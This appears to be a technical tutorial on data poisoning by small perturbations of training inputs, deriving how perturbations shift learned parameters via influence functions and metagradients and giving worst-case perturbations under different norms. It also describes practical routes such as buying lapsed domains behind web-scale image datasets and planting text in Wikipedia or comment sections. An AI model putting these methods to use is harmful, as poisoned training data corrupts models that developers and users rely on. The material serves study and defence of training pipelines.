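# Data poisoning by small perturbations of training inputs

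## The attack and the quantity it maximises

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker changes some of the data but not the learning program, so that training produces a different model. In one version of the attack, the attacker may make only small changes to the inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, and may not change the labels. An altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog and is still labelled "dog", so a person looking through the data would see nothing wrong. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, built training images of this kind that looked just like the originals but flipped a neural network's predictions on test images.

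When changes to the training inputs are very small, calculus shows that the damage grows in proportion to their size, at a rate one can compute from the original model. Real attacks make changes of finite size, often against models that break the assumptions behind the calculus, so the proportional rule may not hold for them.

### Training, loss and the size of a change

A model learns from $n$ samples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$. Its behaviour depends on a list of adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$. A loss function $L$ scores how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on one sample, and training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

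$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

In a toy example, the model is a single number $\theta$, the inputs have no labels, and the loss on an input $x$ is $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$. Training on the inputs 1, 2 and 6 returns their mean, $\hat\theta=3$, because the mean minimises the average loss.

The gradient is the vector of first derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. In the toy case, the gradient of the average loss at $\theta=5$ is $5-3=2$. It is positive, so lowering $\theta$ lowers the loss, and it is zero at the minimum. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how fast the gradient grows as the parameters move away from the minimum. In the toy case, $H$ is 1. If a model had two parameters with curvatures of 100 and 1, the same small push would move the second a hundred times as far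 as the first. Test loss is the loss on samples not used in training. For a test point at 4, the toy model's test loss is $\tfrac12(4-3)^2=0.5$.

A training-input perturbation $\delta$ turns the sample $(x,y)$ into $(x+\delta,y)$. Its size is measured by a norm. For $\delta=(3,-4,0)$, the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute values) is 7, the $\ell_2$ norm (ordinary length) is 5, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm (the largest absolute value) is 4. The norm ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is the set of all perturbations of size at most $\varepsilon$. With pixel values from 0 to 255, an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8 lets every pixel value move by up to 8 steps. The choice of norm also affects how the perturbed image looks. Demontis, Melis and colleagues explain in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) that attackers under an $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ limit normally change all the pixels faintly,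 while attackers under an $\ell_1$ limit change a few strongly, which looks like salt-and-pepper noise.

### The two-level problem

The attacker wants the perturbations that do the most harm after training has run its course. Written out, that is one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ L_{\text{test}}\big(\hat\theta(\delta)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta(\delta)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\theta)$$

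The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training run on data that the attacker has changed, and the outer problem is the attacker's search over changes. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, formulates the targeted case with the same two levels but a different goal. The attacker minimises the loss towards a chosen wrong answer, rather than pushing the model away from the right one, with the perturbations confined to, for example, an $\ell_\infty$ ball around the clean data.

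Loss amplification is the increase in test loss per unit of perturbation size:

$$\frac{L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta(\delta))-L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

The denominator is $\varepsilon$, the limit on the perturbation of each sample, however many samples the attacker changes. In the toy case, suppose the attacker may move each of the three inputs by up to 0.3. The test point lies above the mean, so the worst choice is to lower all three by 0.3. Training then returns 2.7 instead of 3 (a parameter shift of −0.3), the test loss rises from 0.5 to 0.845, and the loss amplification is 0.345/0.3, or 1.15. The proportional rule, which uses the slope at zero perturbation, gives exactly 1. The error is modest at this radius, but at a radius of 3 the rule gives a test loss increase of 3, while the true increase is 7.5.

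For models with more than one parameter, the attack is hard to compute because of the inner problem, which is training the model. An attacker who perturbs a test input works with fixed parameters, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction in which to change it. An attacker who perturbs a training input would have to retrain the model to measure the exact effect of each candidate change. Demontis and colleagues search for the worst input in small steps, following the gradient of the attacker's objective and moving back into the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. They report that this search typically converges only after about a hundred steps, so retraining at every step would take about a hundred training runs to place one sample. To avoid that, the attacker needs a derivative that passes through training itself, and Demontis and colleagues give this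 as the reason why poisoning attacks are harder to derive than attacks on test inputs. Koh and Liang also say that retraining takes too much computation, and instead use influence functions, which give a first-order estimate of how the learned model changes.

The formula also assumes that training finds the minimum of the average loss, and that this minimum is unique. Neither is guaranteed for neural networks, and engineers often stop training early. The victim's parameters may therefore differ from the $\hat\theta(\delta)$ of the inner problem even without an attack.

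Early work was limited to models for which the inner problem can be solved exactly. Goldblum and colleagues trace this work back through a 2008 attack by Nelson and co-workers, who put words from legitimate mail into messages that a spam filter would learn as spam, so that it later classified legitimate mail as spam too. In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used the two-level approach to attack support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin, aiming to reduce overall performance. In 2015, Mei and Zhu proved that the approach yields optimal training-set attacks for simple models. According to Goldblum and colleagues, most other poisoning methods can be seen as heuristics for the same two-level problem.

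### What defines an attacker

The formula leaves several things open, and the damage depends heavily on how one fills them in.

The damage depends partly on how many training inputs the attacker may change. In the toy case, an attacker who could move only one of the three inputs by 0.3 would raise the test loss by 0.105 instead of 0.345, and changing one input among a million would have almost no effect. The norm matters as well as the radius. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains perturbations whose $\ell_2$ length is about 55 times $\varepsilon$. A figure for loss amplification is therefore hard to interpret without its norm, and comparing figures across norms is misleading.

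Attacks also differ in their aim. In a targeted attack, $L_{\text{test}}$ is the loss on one or a few test points, and the attacker is content for the model to work normally otherwise. Goldblum and colleagues cite an attack on speech recognition that changes how the system transcribes one particular digit when one particular person says it. In an average-loss attack, $L_{\text{test}}$ is the mean loss over the whole test distribution, and the attacker wants the model to perform poorly overall. In the security literature, targeted attacks are called integrity violations and average-loss attacks availability violations.

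The last of these choices is how much the attacker knows. Demontis and colleagues divide this knowledge into the training data, the model's input features, the learning algorithm with its objective, and the learned parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. Few real attackers do, but this case gives an upper bound on the harm. In their black-box setting, the attacker knows the input features and little else, and cannot query the victim's model. The attacker therefore collects similar data, trains a surrogate model on it, crafts the perturbations against the surrogate, and hopes that they also work against the victim's model.

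Other kinds of poisoning fall outside the two-level problem as written above. Label flipping changes $y_i$ and leaves $x_i$ unchanged. An attacker who inserts new samples can choose whole data points freely, with no original to stay close to. A backdoor attack teaches the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small pattern, which the attacker must later add to a test input.

### How an outsider reaches the training data

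*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheap way to poison large image collections. The maintainers of many such collections publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images, and users download each image from its address. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, an attacker can buy it and choose which images later downloaders receive. The captions stay fixed in the published list, so the attacker controls the inputs but not the labels, as in the two-level problem.

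At July 2023 prices, an attacker could spend less than $60 a year to control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset the group studied. In LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million image–caption pairs, that is about 40,000 images. New datasets were also vulnerable. When COYO-700M was released in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that cost under $1,000 in total, because the list had taken nearly a year to assemble and the domains had expired in the meantime. The group also bought six domains per dataset, logged the incoming requests, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

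They then used their own machines to simulate an attack. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, flipped the trained model's classification of a chosen image in 60% of cases. Because the images were replaced entirely, the result is weak evidence about perturbations inside a norm ball. The group also searched two of the collections for traces of a past attack and found none. The one suspicious domain in the older collection belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements.

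The route is narrower now but still open. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets added cryptographic hashes, which change if a single bit of the image changes. The group also added a hash-checking option to *img2dataset*, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. The tool's PyPI page lists the check as off by default. A practical reason to leave it off is that websites often resize and re-encode images, so a strict check rejects far more harmless images than poisoned ones. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hashes.

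People still publish and use lists of links. LAION (2024) re-released its largest collection as a list of links after removing those to suspected child abuse material. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand told developers to treat the purchase of lapsed domains as a viable threat and recommended hash checks. But they repeated the 2023 prices, and it is unclear what the same share of a dataset would cost today.

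Text can be poisoned in other ways, but these fit the norm-ball model poorly because a word can't be changed by 1%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits to land just before Wikipedia's scheduled snapshots could get malicious text into 6.5% of its English articles, before allowing for obstacles such as bans and limits on editing. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied comment sections. They estimated that 3.4% of crawled pages carry comments, about 72% of planted comments survive text extraction, and 5.5% of those pass developers' filters, which leaves about 0.13% of pages with poison in the final training set. Both the comments and most imaginable Wikipedia edits add new content instead of slightly changing existing text.

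Someone who buys a lapsed domain can serve any picture from it, so even with images the change need not be small. Carlini and colleagues point out that attacks on uncurated data have little need for stealth. A small radius makes more sense when someone inspects the data, or when the person making the change owns the picture and wants other people to go on enjoying it. The second case is already common enough to study. Goldblum and colleagues describe tools such as LowKey, which perturbs photographs of faces before their owners post them, so that face-recognition systems fail to match them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) identifies 3,312 actions against AI in 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities. Most were aimed at crawlers or training data, and the methods included cloaking images. The people doing this are probably artists and ordinary users more often than criminals, but they face the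 same constraint as the attacker in the formula, because the picture still has to look right and the perturbation therefore has to stay within $\varepsilon$.

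## How a changed training input moves the learned parameters

An attacker who stays within $\varepsilon$ still has endlessly many perturbations to choose from and cannot retrain the model to try out each one. A cheap estimate is possible because gradient-based training uses a sample only through its parameter gradient, $\nabla_\theta L(x,y;\theta)$, a vector with one entry per parameter. Changing the input from $x$ to $x+\delta$ changes that vector, and for a small $\delta$ the change is roughly linear:

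$$\nabla_\theta L(x+\delta,y;\theta)-\nabla_\theta L(x,y;\theta)\approx M\delta,\qquad M=\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(x,y;\theta)$$

The mixed derivative $M$ is a matrix with one row for each of the $p$ parameters and one column for each of the $d$ numbers in the input. Each entry is the rate at which one component of the gradient changes with one input number, such as a pixel value. In the toy model that learns the mean of its inputs, the gradient on an input $x$ is $\theta-x$, so $M=-1$ and raising $x$ by 0.1 lowers the gradient by 0.1.

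How far the altered gradient moves the parameters depends on how much training follows. The shift is easiest to calculate for a model trained to its optimum.

### At a trained optimum

Write $R(\theta)$ for the average training loss, so that $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$ at the learned parameters $\hat\theta$. Now perturb one of the $n$ samples. The average loss gains the new sample's loss and loses the old one's, each with weight $1/n$, and its minimum moves to some $\hat\theta+\Delta\theta$ where the new gradient is zero:

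$$\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta\theta)+\frac1n\Big[\nabla_\theta L(x+\delta,y;\hat\theta+\Delta\theta)-\nabla_\theta L(x,y;\hat\theta+\Delta\theta)\Big]=0$$

Both terms simplify if the changes are small. The first is approximately $\nabla R(\hat\theta)+H\Delta\theta$, with $H$ the Hessian, and this is just $H\Delta\theta$ because $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$. The bracket is approximately $M\delta$, with $M$ taken at the old parameters $\hat\theta$. Using the old parameters there costs only an error proportional to $\delta$ times $\Delta\theta$, a product of two small quantities. What remains is the linear equation $H\Delta\theta+\frac1n M\delta\approx0$, with the solution

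$$\Delta\theta\approx-\frac1n H^{-1}M\delta$$

The factor $1/n$ appears because the changed sample is one of $n$. The inverse Hessian appears because the parameters must move until the gradient of the whole dataset cancels the change, and in a flat direction they must move far. In the toy model the formula gives $\Delta\theta=\delta/n$, which is exactly how much a mean changes when one of its inputs changes by $\delta$.

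The implicit function theorem makes the argument rigorous. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, use it to tune hyperparameters, the settings that an engineer normally fixes before training. In one experiment, they treated the pixels of a small synthetic training set, up to 307,200 of them, as hyperparameters and adjusted them to lower the loss on real images. A poisoner needs the same derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels, but uses it to raise the loss.

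Koh and Liang derive the formula differently, and their intermediate result is useful in itself. Instead of sliding the input from $x$ to $x+\delta$, they slide weight from the old sample to the new one. They minimise $R(\theta)+wL(x+\delta,y;\theta)-wL(x,y;\theta)$, where $w=0$ is the original dataset and $w=1/n$ is the dataset after a complete replacement. The classical influence function gives the response to extra weight on a sample as $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L$ per unit of weight. Applying it once to the sample that gains weight and once, with the sign reversed, to the sample that loses it gives

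$$\Delta\theta\approx-\frac1n H^{-1}\Big[\nabla_\theta L(x+\delta,y;\hat\theta)-\nabla_\theta L(x,y;\hat\theta)\Big]$$

(One line of Koh and Liang's paper has the wrong sign at this step. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, a paper on poisoning through small edits to training data, print it correctly.)

This version requires only the weight $1/n$ to be small, as it is in any large dataset, so $\delta$ can be any size. The formula therefore also covers discrete changes, such as a replaced word or a changed label. A word can't change gradually, but a sample's weight can shift gradually from the sentence with the old word to the sentence with the new one. Koh and Liang point out this use but did not test it. If $\delta$ is also small, the bracket becomes $M\delta$, which gives the earlier formula.

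A small regression shows how the two versions differ. The model predicts $y$ as $\theta x$ with loss $\tfrac12(y-\theta x)^2$, and training it on the points $(1,2)$ and $(2,2)$ gives $\hat\theta=1.2$.

| Change to the first input | True parameter shift | Version for any $\delta$ | Version for small $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 to 1.1 | −0.0100 | −0.0104 | −0.0080 |
| from 1 to 2 | −0.20 | −0.32 | −0.08 |

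The version for any $\delta$ is wrong here because it keeps the old Hessian of 2.5, although the larger input raises the curvature to 4. With only two samples, the replaced one has half the weight. Among thousands of samples, one replacement would hardly change the Hessian, and the error would almost vanish. But if the attacker perturbs every sample, the perturbed samples have a total weight of 1 however large the dataset is, so the estimate stays accurate only for a small $\delta$.

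### After one gradient step

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At step $k$ the program draws a batch of $B$ samples, averages their gradients, and moves the parameters a little way against the average. In the notation of Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the rule is

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\nabla_\theta L(x_i,y_i;\theta_k)$$

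where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate. Suppose that two training runs start from the same parameters and draw the same batches, but one run uses the perturbed sample. Until that sample first comes up, the runs are identical. Right after the step that uses it, they differ by exactly $-\eta_k/B$ times the change in the sample's gradient, so to first order

$$\Delta\theta\approx-\frac{\eta_k}{B}M_k\delta$$

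with $M_k$ taken at $\theta_k$. Compared with the formula at the optimum, $B$ has replaced $n$ and $\eta_k$ has replaced $H^{-1}$. There is no Hessian because a single step doesn't search for the point where the gradient vanishes. It only moves the parameters by a fixed multiple of the gradient they already have.

The shift after one training step can point in quite a different direction from the shift at the optimum. In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1, equal pushes moved the optimum a hundred times as far along the flatter direction, but a single step moves the parameters equally far along both. Several methods for tuning hyperparameters still replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which Lorraine and colleagues point out is the same as following a single training step.

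The formula is for plain SGD. Many engineers instead use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's gradient using running averages of past gradients. An altered gradient therefore also affects later steps through those averages.

### Through a whole training run

Once the two runs have separated, every later gradient differs as well, even in batches that don't contain the perturbed sample. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, worked out this effect for deleted samples. If the runs are $\Delta\theta_k$ apart, their batch gradients differ by about $H_k\Delta\theta_k$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on that batch. The next step therefore turns the gap into $(I-\eta_kH_k)\Delta\theta_k$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. For a perturbed input, one adds the direct effect from the previous section:

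$$\Delta\theta_{k+1}\approx(I-\eta_kH_k)\,\Delta\theta_k-\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,c_kM_k\delta$$

Here $c_k$ is 1 if the batch contains the perturbed sample and 0 if it does not. Starting from $\Delta\theta_0=0$ and applying the rule $T$ times gives

$$\Delta\theta_T\approx-\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\big(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1}\big)\cdots\big(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1}\big)\,\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,c_kM_k\delta$$

Each term is the direct effect of one step, carried forward by all later steps. Along a direction with curvature $h$, every later step multiplies the gap by $1-\eta h$. With a learning rate of 0.1, about 0.5% of the gap remains after fifty steps if the curvature is 1, and 99.5% remains if it is 0.001. The effect of a sample used early in training therefore remains mainly in flat directions. Where the curvature is negative, as it can be in a neural network, the factor exceeds 1 and later training widens the gap.

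The formula at the optimum is a special case of this sum. Take gradient descent on the full dataset ($B=n$) with a constant learning rate, and a loss that is quadratic in $\theta$, so that the Hessian is the same everywhere. If the run starts at $\hat\theta$, the mixed derivative also stays the same to first order, and

$$\Delta\theta_T\approx-\frac1n\left[\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(I-\eta H)^t\right]M\delta$$

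Along a direction with curvature $h$, the bracket is a geometric series with the sum

$$\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(1-\eta h)^t=\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^T}{h}$$

If $\eta h$ lies between 0 and 2, $(1-\eta h)^T$ tends to zero as $T$ grows, and the sum tends to $1/h$. The same happens in every direction, so the bracket tends to $H^{-1}$, which gives the formula at the optimum again. In the toy model, with all three inputs lowered by 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter shift is −0.03 after one step and −0.195 after ten, and it approaches −0.3 with further training.

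The finite sum also shows that the formula at the optimum can be inaccurate when training stops early. For a curvature of 0.001, the formula uses $1/h=1{,}000$, but after 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the sum is only about 95. The parameters have then moved less than a tenth as far as the formula predicts, in a flat direction, where the predicted shifts are largest. Since engineers often stop training early, the formula is likely to overstate how far a perturbation moves the parameters along such directions.

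When a run starts far from the optimum, $M_k$ changes as the parameters move. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, prove that the derivative through the run still converges to the derivative at the optimum, provided that every step multiplies the distance to the optimum by at most a fixed $\rho<1$ and the update rule is smooth enough. Their error bound has two terms, one proportional to $\rho^k$ and the other to $k\rho^{k-1}$. The second term can grow before it shrinks, and for $\rho=0.99$ it grows for about 100 steps. In a least-squares example, the derivative moved away from its limit at first, even though the parameters steadily approached the optimum.

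Mehmood and colleagues recommend leaving the early steps out of the differentiation, which brings the result closer to the derivative at the optimum. But if a poisoner's victim stops training after 50 steps, the correct derivative is the one through all 50, even if it is far from the derivative at the optimum.

### From the parameter shift to the test loss

By the chain rule, a small parameter shift changes the test loss by about $\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta)^\top\Delta\theta$. Inserting the shift at the optimum gives the linear prediction:

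$$\Delta L_{\text{test}}\approx g^\top\delta,\qquad g=-\frac1n M^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta)$$

Each entry of the vector $g$ is the rate at which the test loss rises as the corresponding number in the training input rises. For a single gradient step, $g$ is $-\frac{\eta_k}{B}M_k^\top\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}(\theta_{k+1})$. For a whole run, it is the metagradient. In both cases, the attacker can look for the $\delta$ in the norm ball that maximizes $g^\top\delta$ instead of retraining repeatedly.

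In the toy model with the test point at 4, the gradient of the test loss is −1, so $g=-\tfrac13$ for each input. Based on this gradient, lowering one input by 0.3 should raise the test loss by 0.1. The true increase is 0.105. The parameter shift is exact in this model, so the error comes entirely from the curvature of the test loss.

Koh and Liang omit the factor $1/n$ where they define the gradient $g$ but include it where they explain how to compute $g$. The omission doesn't change the direction of $g$, and it didn't affect their attack, which used only the signs of its entries. But if $g$ is used to predict the amount of damage, leaving out the factor makes the prediction $n$ times too large, or 1,800 times too large for their collection of 1,800 dog and fish photographs.

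When the attacker perturbs several samples, each one adds its own term to the gradient of the average loss. The equation for $\Delta\theta$ is linear, so the effects add up:

$$\Delta\theta\approx-\frac1n H^{-1}\sum_i M_i\delta_i,\qquad \Delta L_{\text{test}}\approx\sum_i g_i^\top\delta_i$$

The attacker can therefore compute each sample's perturbation separately and apply them together. If every sample is perturbed, the sum has $n$ terms, each with a factor of $1/n$, so a large dataset no longer weakens the attack.

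The effects of changing several inputs add only to first order. In the toy model, lowering one input by 0.3 has an effect of 0.105, and three times that is 0.315, but lowering all three together has an effect of 0.345. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of work on how training samples affect models, reports that a group of related samples can have a total effect much larger than the sum of the individual effects. The studies it cites mostly concern whole samples rather than slightly altered ones, and the effects of small perturbations should be closer to additive. But an attacker deliberately pushes all the samples in the same harmful direction, and a simple sum is most likely to underestimate the total in that case.

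### Computing the prediction without the matrices

For a network with ten million parameters and a single colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $M$ has about 31 billion entries and the Hessian has $10^{14}$. An attacker never has to form either matrix explicitly.

The prediction needs only the product $M^\top v$, where $v=H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}$. Entry $j$ of that product is

$$\sum_a v_a\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial x_j\,\partial\theta_a}=\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\sum_a v_a\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_a}$$

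The sum on the right is the inner product of the sample's gradient with $v$, a single number. The whole product is therefore the gradient of that number with respect to the input:

$$M^\top v=\nabla_x\big\langle\nabla_\theta L(x,y;\theta),\,v\big\rangle$$

In practice, the attacker computes the sample's parameter gradient, takes its inner product with $v$, and differentiates the result with respect to the pixels while treating $v$ as a constant. All common machine-learning software can do this with automatic differentiation, which takes a small multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary gradient. Rosser and colleagues compute their perturbations this way.

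Computing $v$ also requires only products. By the same trick, $Hu$ is the gradient with respect to $\theta$ of $\langle\nabla R(\theta),u\rangle$, for any vector $u$. Koh and Liang describe two ways of getting from such products to $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}$. One is the conjugate gradient method, which searches for the minimum of $\tfrac12u^\top Hu-u^\top\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}$, and that minimum lies exactly at the required vector. The other is to repeat

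$$v_j=\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}+(I-H)\,v_{j-1}$$

until the result settles, estimating $H$ from a randomly drawn sample each time. If some curvature is too large for this to converge, they scale the loss down. The repetition adds up the same series that turned a long training run into $H^{-1}$, so in effect it simulates gradient descent around the optimum. And because $v$ depends on the test loss but not on the training sample, the attacker computes it once and reuses it for every sample. Large networks call for further approximations to $H$, which add an error of their own.

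For a whole training run, the products go backwards in time. Let $a_k$ be the derivative of the final test loss with respect to the parameters at step $k$. It starts at the end of training and works back:

$$a_T=\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}(\theta_T),\qquad a_k=(I-\eta_kH_k)\,a_{k+1},\qquad g=-\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,c_kM_k^\top a_{k+1}$$

At each step, the attacker multiplies $a_{k+1}$ by the Hessian once to get $a_k$ and uses the inner-product shortcut once to get that step's contribution to $g$. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) gives the recurrence for any training procedure that updates a state step by step. The state can include Adam's running averages, so the method also covers optimisers for which the plain SGD formula fails.

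One could instead run the recursion for $\Delta\theta_k$ forwards alongside training, which needs little memory. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) does this to follow the effect of changing one sample's weight. But each forward pass handles only one chosen perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues perturb the pixels of 1,000 small colour images, which together have 3,072,000 values. Finding the derivative for every value would take 3,072,000 forward passes, but only one backward sweep.

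The backward sweep needs the state of the training run at every step, from last to first, and storing every state is impractical for a large model. Applying automatic differentiation to the whole run as a single program takes even more memory, because the software stores the intermediate results of every operation. According to Engstrom and colleagues, that would take terabytes even for a toy network that recognises handwritten digits.

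Their algorithm, REPLAY, stores a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of the training. This works only if training is deterministic, so they fix the order of the data and all other randomness. Suppose a run passes through 16 states, numbered 0 to 15. REPLAY could store states 0, 4, 8 and 12. It restarts training from state 12 to recreate 13, 14 and 15, goes backwards from 15 to 12, and deletes these four states. It then does the same from state 8, then 4, then 0. For longer runs, it subdivides the segments again in the same way. If it splits each segment into $k$ parts (here a number the user chooses), it stores on the order of $k\log_kT$ states and does the work of about $1+\log_kT$ training runs, in addition to the differentiation itself. With 4,096 states and $k=16$, that means at most 48 stored states and about four training runs. This gives the exact derivative, and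 Engstrom and colleagues report that the method works for models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps.

Bae and colleagues save memory by dividing training into segments and approximating the gradients and Hessians as statistically unchanging within each one, so they need only a few saved models (six in their experiments).

### Where the assumptions enter

These formulas need a smooth loss because the mixed derivative and the Hessian are both second derivatives. Many models don't have one. A support vector machine, for example, uses the hinge loss, which has a kink. Koh and Liang explain that the second derivative on either side of the kink carries no information about how close a sample is to it, and their estimates of the effect of removing a sample were far too large. They left the trained model unchanged and used a smoothed version of the loss only to calculate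 influence.

For standard training routines, Engstrom and colleagues found that metagradients were often infinite and generally useless for optimisation, even though REPLAY computes them exactly. They attribute this to the final loss not varying smoothly with the training data. An exact slope at $\delta=0$ is of little use if the loss changes direction several times before $\delta$ reaches the edge of the norm ball. Placing the normalisation layers before the nonlinearities and scaling down the network's final output made the loss vary much more smoothly, but slightly reduced accuracy. A poisoner usually can't make these changes, because the victim designs the training routine.

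Only the formula at the optimum assumes that the loss has a unique minimum and that training reaches it. Its derivation uses this assumption to set the gradient to zero before and after the change, and again to invert $H$. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) justifies both steps by assuming that the average loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neural network losses are not strictly convex. Koh and Liang show that the formula is still meaningful when training has stopped short of a minimum. A Newton step from that point (a jump to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation) is approximately the sum of a part that would have happened anyway and a part due to the changed sample, and the formula gives the second part. If $H$ has negative curvature in some directions, they add a multiple of the identity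 to it before inverting.

Influence functions also have trouble with training in several stages, such as on a huge general dataset and then on a smaller specialised one. Bae and colleagues point out that influence functions cannot separate the stages, and that applying them to the combined data assumes the final parameters are optimal for both datasets. The formula for a whole run handles this case because it tracks the effect of a first-stage perturbation through the steps of the second stage.

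The metagradient requires a particular training run instead of a unique optimum, with known starting parameters and a known order of batches. An attacker rarely knows either the parameters or the order. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat the trained model as a random draw and ask how a change in the data alters the distribution of possible models. They also prove that, under certain assumptions that don't include convexity, differentiating through training yields influence functions in the limit of long training. Their proof covers reweighted samples, but it gives some reason to use the formula at the optimum for networks that violate its textbook assumptions.

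The linear prediction assumes that both $\delta$ and $\Delta\theta$ are small. Approximating the change in the gradient by $M\delta$ requires a small $\delta$, and treating $H$ as constant and the test loss as linear requires a small $\Delta\theta$. The norm ball limits only $\delta$. In a direction where the curvature is 0.001, the inverse Hessian multiplies a change in the average gradient by 1,000, so a perturbation too faint to see can still move the parameters far enough to make the linear prediction wrong.

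## The worst perturbation in a norm ball and the role of Jacobian norms

Where the linear prediction holds, the most harmful perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ is the one that maximises $g^\top\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the test loss with respect to the training input. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}g^\top\delta=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_*$$

Here $\|g\|_*$ is the dual norm of $g$, the largest value that $g^\top u$ can reach when $u$ has size 1. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the linear theory's predicted loss amplification, $\|g\|_*$.

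| Norm that limits $\delta$ | Dual norm of $g$ | Worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | $\ell_2$ | $\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, pointing along $g$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, so every entry is $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ |
| $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$ | $\pm\varepsilon$ on the entry where $\lvert g_j\rvert$ is largest, zero elsewhere |

Under an $\ell_2$ limit, $g^\top\delta$ is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the attacker points $\delta$ in the direction of $g$. An $\ell_\infty$ limit lets every pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$, and the attacker changes each one by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. An $\ell_1$ limit applies to the total change across pixels, so the attacker puts all of it on the pixel where $|g_i|$ is largest. Demontis and colleagues derive these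 solutions for attacks on test inputs and carry them over to poisoning. (Their $\ell_1$ solution has entries of $\pm1$ where it should have $\pm\varepsilon$.) Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 255. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker stops at those limits, while an $\ell_1$ attacker applies any remaining change to the pixel with the next largest $|g_i|$.

Random noise does much less harm than the worst perturbation of the same size. If every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the test loss typically changes by about $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, compared with $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ for the worst perturbation. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the worst-case change is about 55 times larger if all entries of $g$ are equally large. A model that performs well despite noisy training data may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker.

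An attacker who computes the gradient on a surrogate model gets only a fraction of the maximum effect that the linear theory predicts for a white-box attacker. Demontis and colleagues show that, under an $\ell_2$ limit, this fraction is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's, so an angle of 60 degrees halves the effect.

### When one step is not enough

The solutions in the table need only one gradient, taken at the original input. Rosser and colleagues pose the same linear problem for training documents but solve it by projected gradient steps, the search described earlier. If the gradient stays fixed, enough of these steps lead to the solution in the table. The steps become useful when the attacker recomputes the gradient along the way, because $M$, $H$ and the test gradient all change as the data change.

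A single step can overshoot, as in the two-point regression from the previous section. The model $\theta x$, trained on $(1,2)$ and $(2,2)$, has $\hat\theta=1.2$. Its loss on the test point $(1,1)$ is 0.020 and rises with $\theta$. The gradient of $\hat\theta$ with respect to the first input is negative, so with $\varepsilon=0.5$ the linear solution lowers that input from 1 to 0.5, for a predicted test loss of 0.028. The attack instead reduces the loss to 0.016, because $\hat\theta$ peaks when the input is about 0.83 and declines as the input is lowered further. Small steps, with the gradient recomputed each time, would stop near the peak, at a loss of 0.021.

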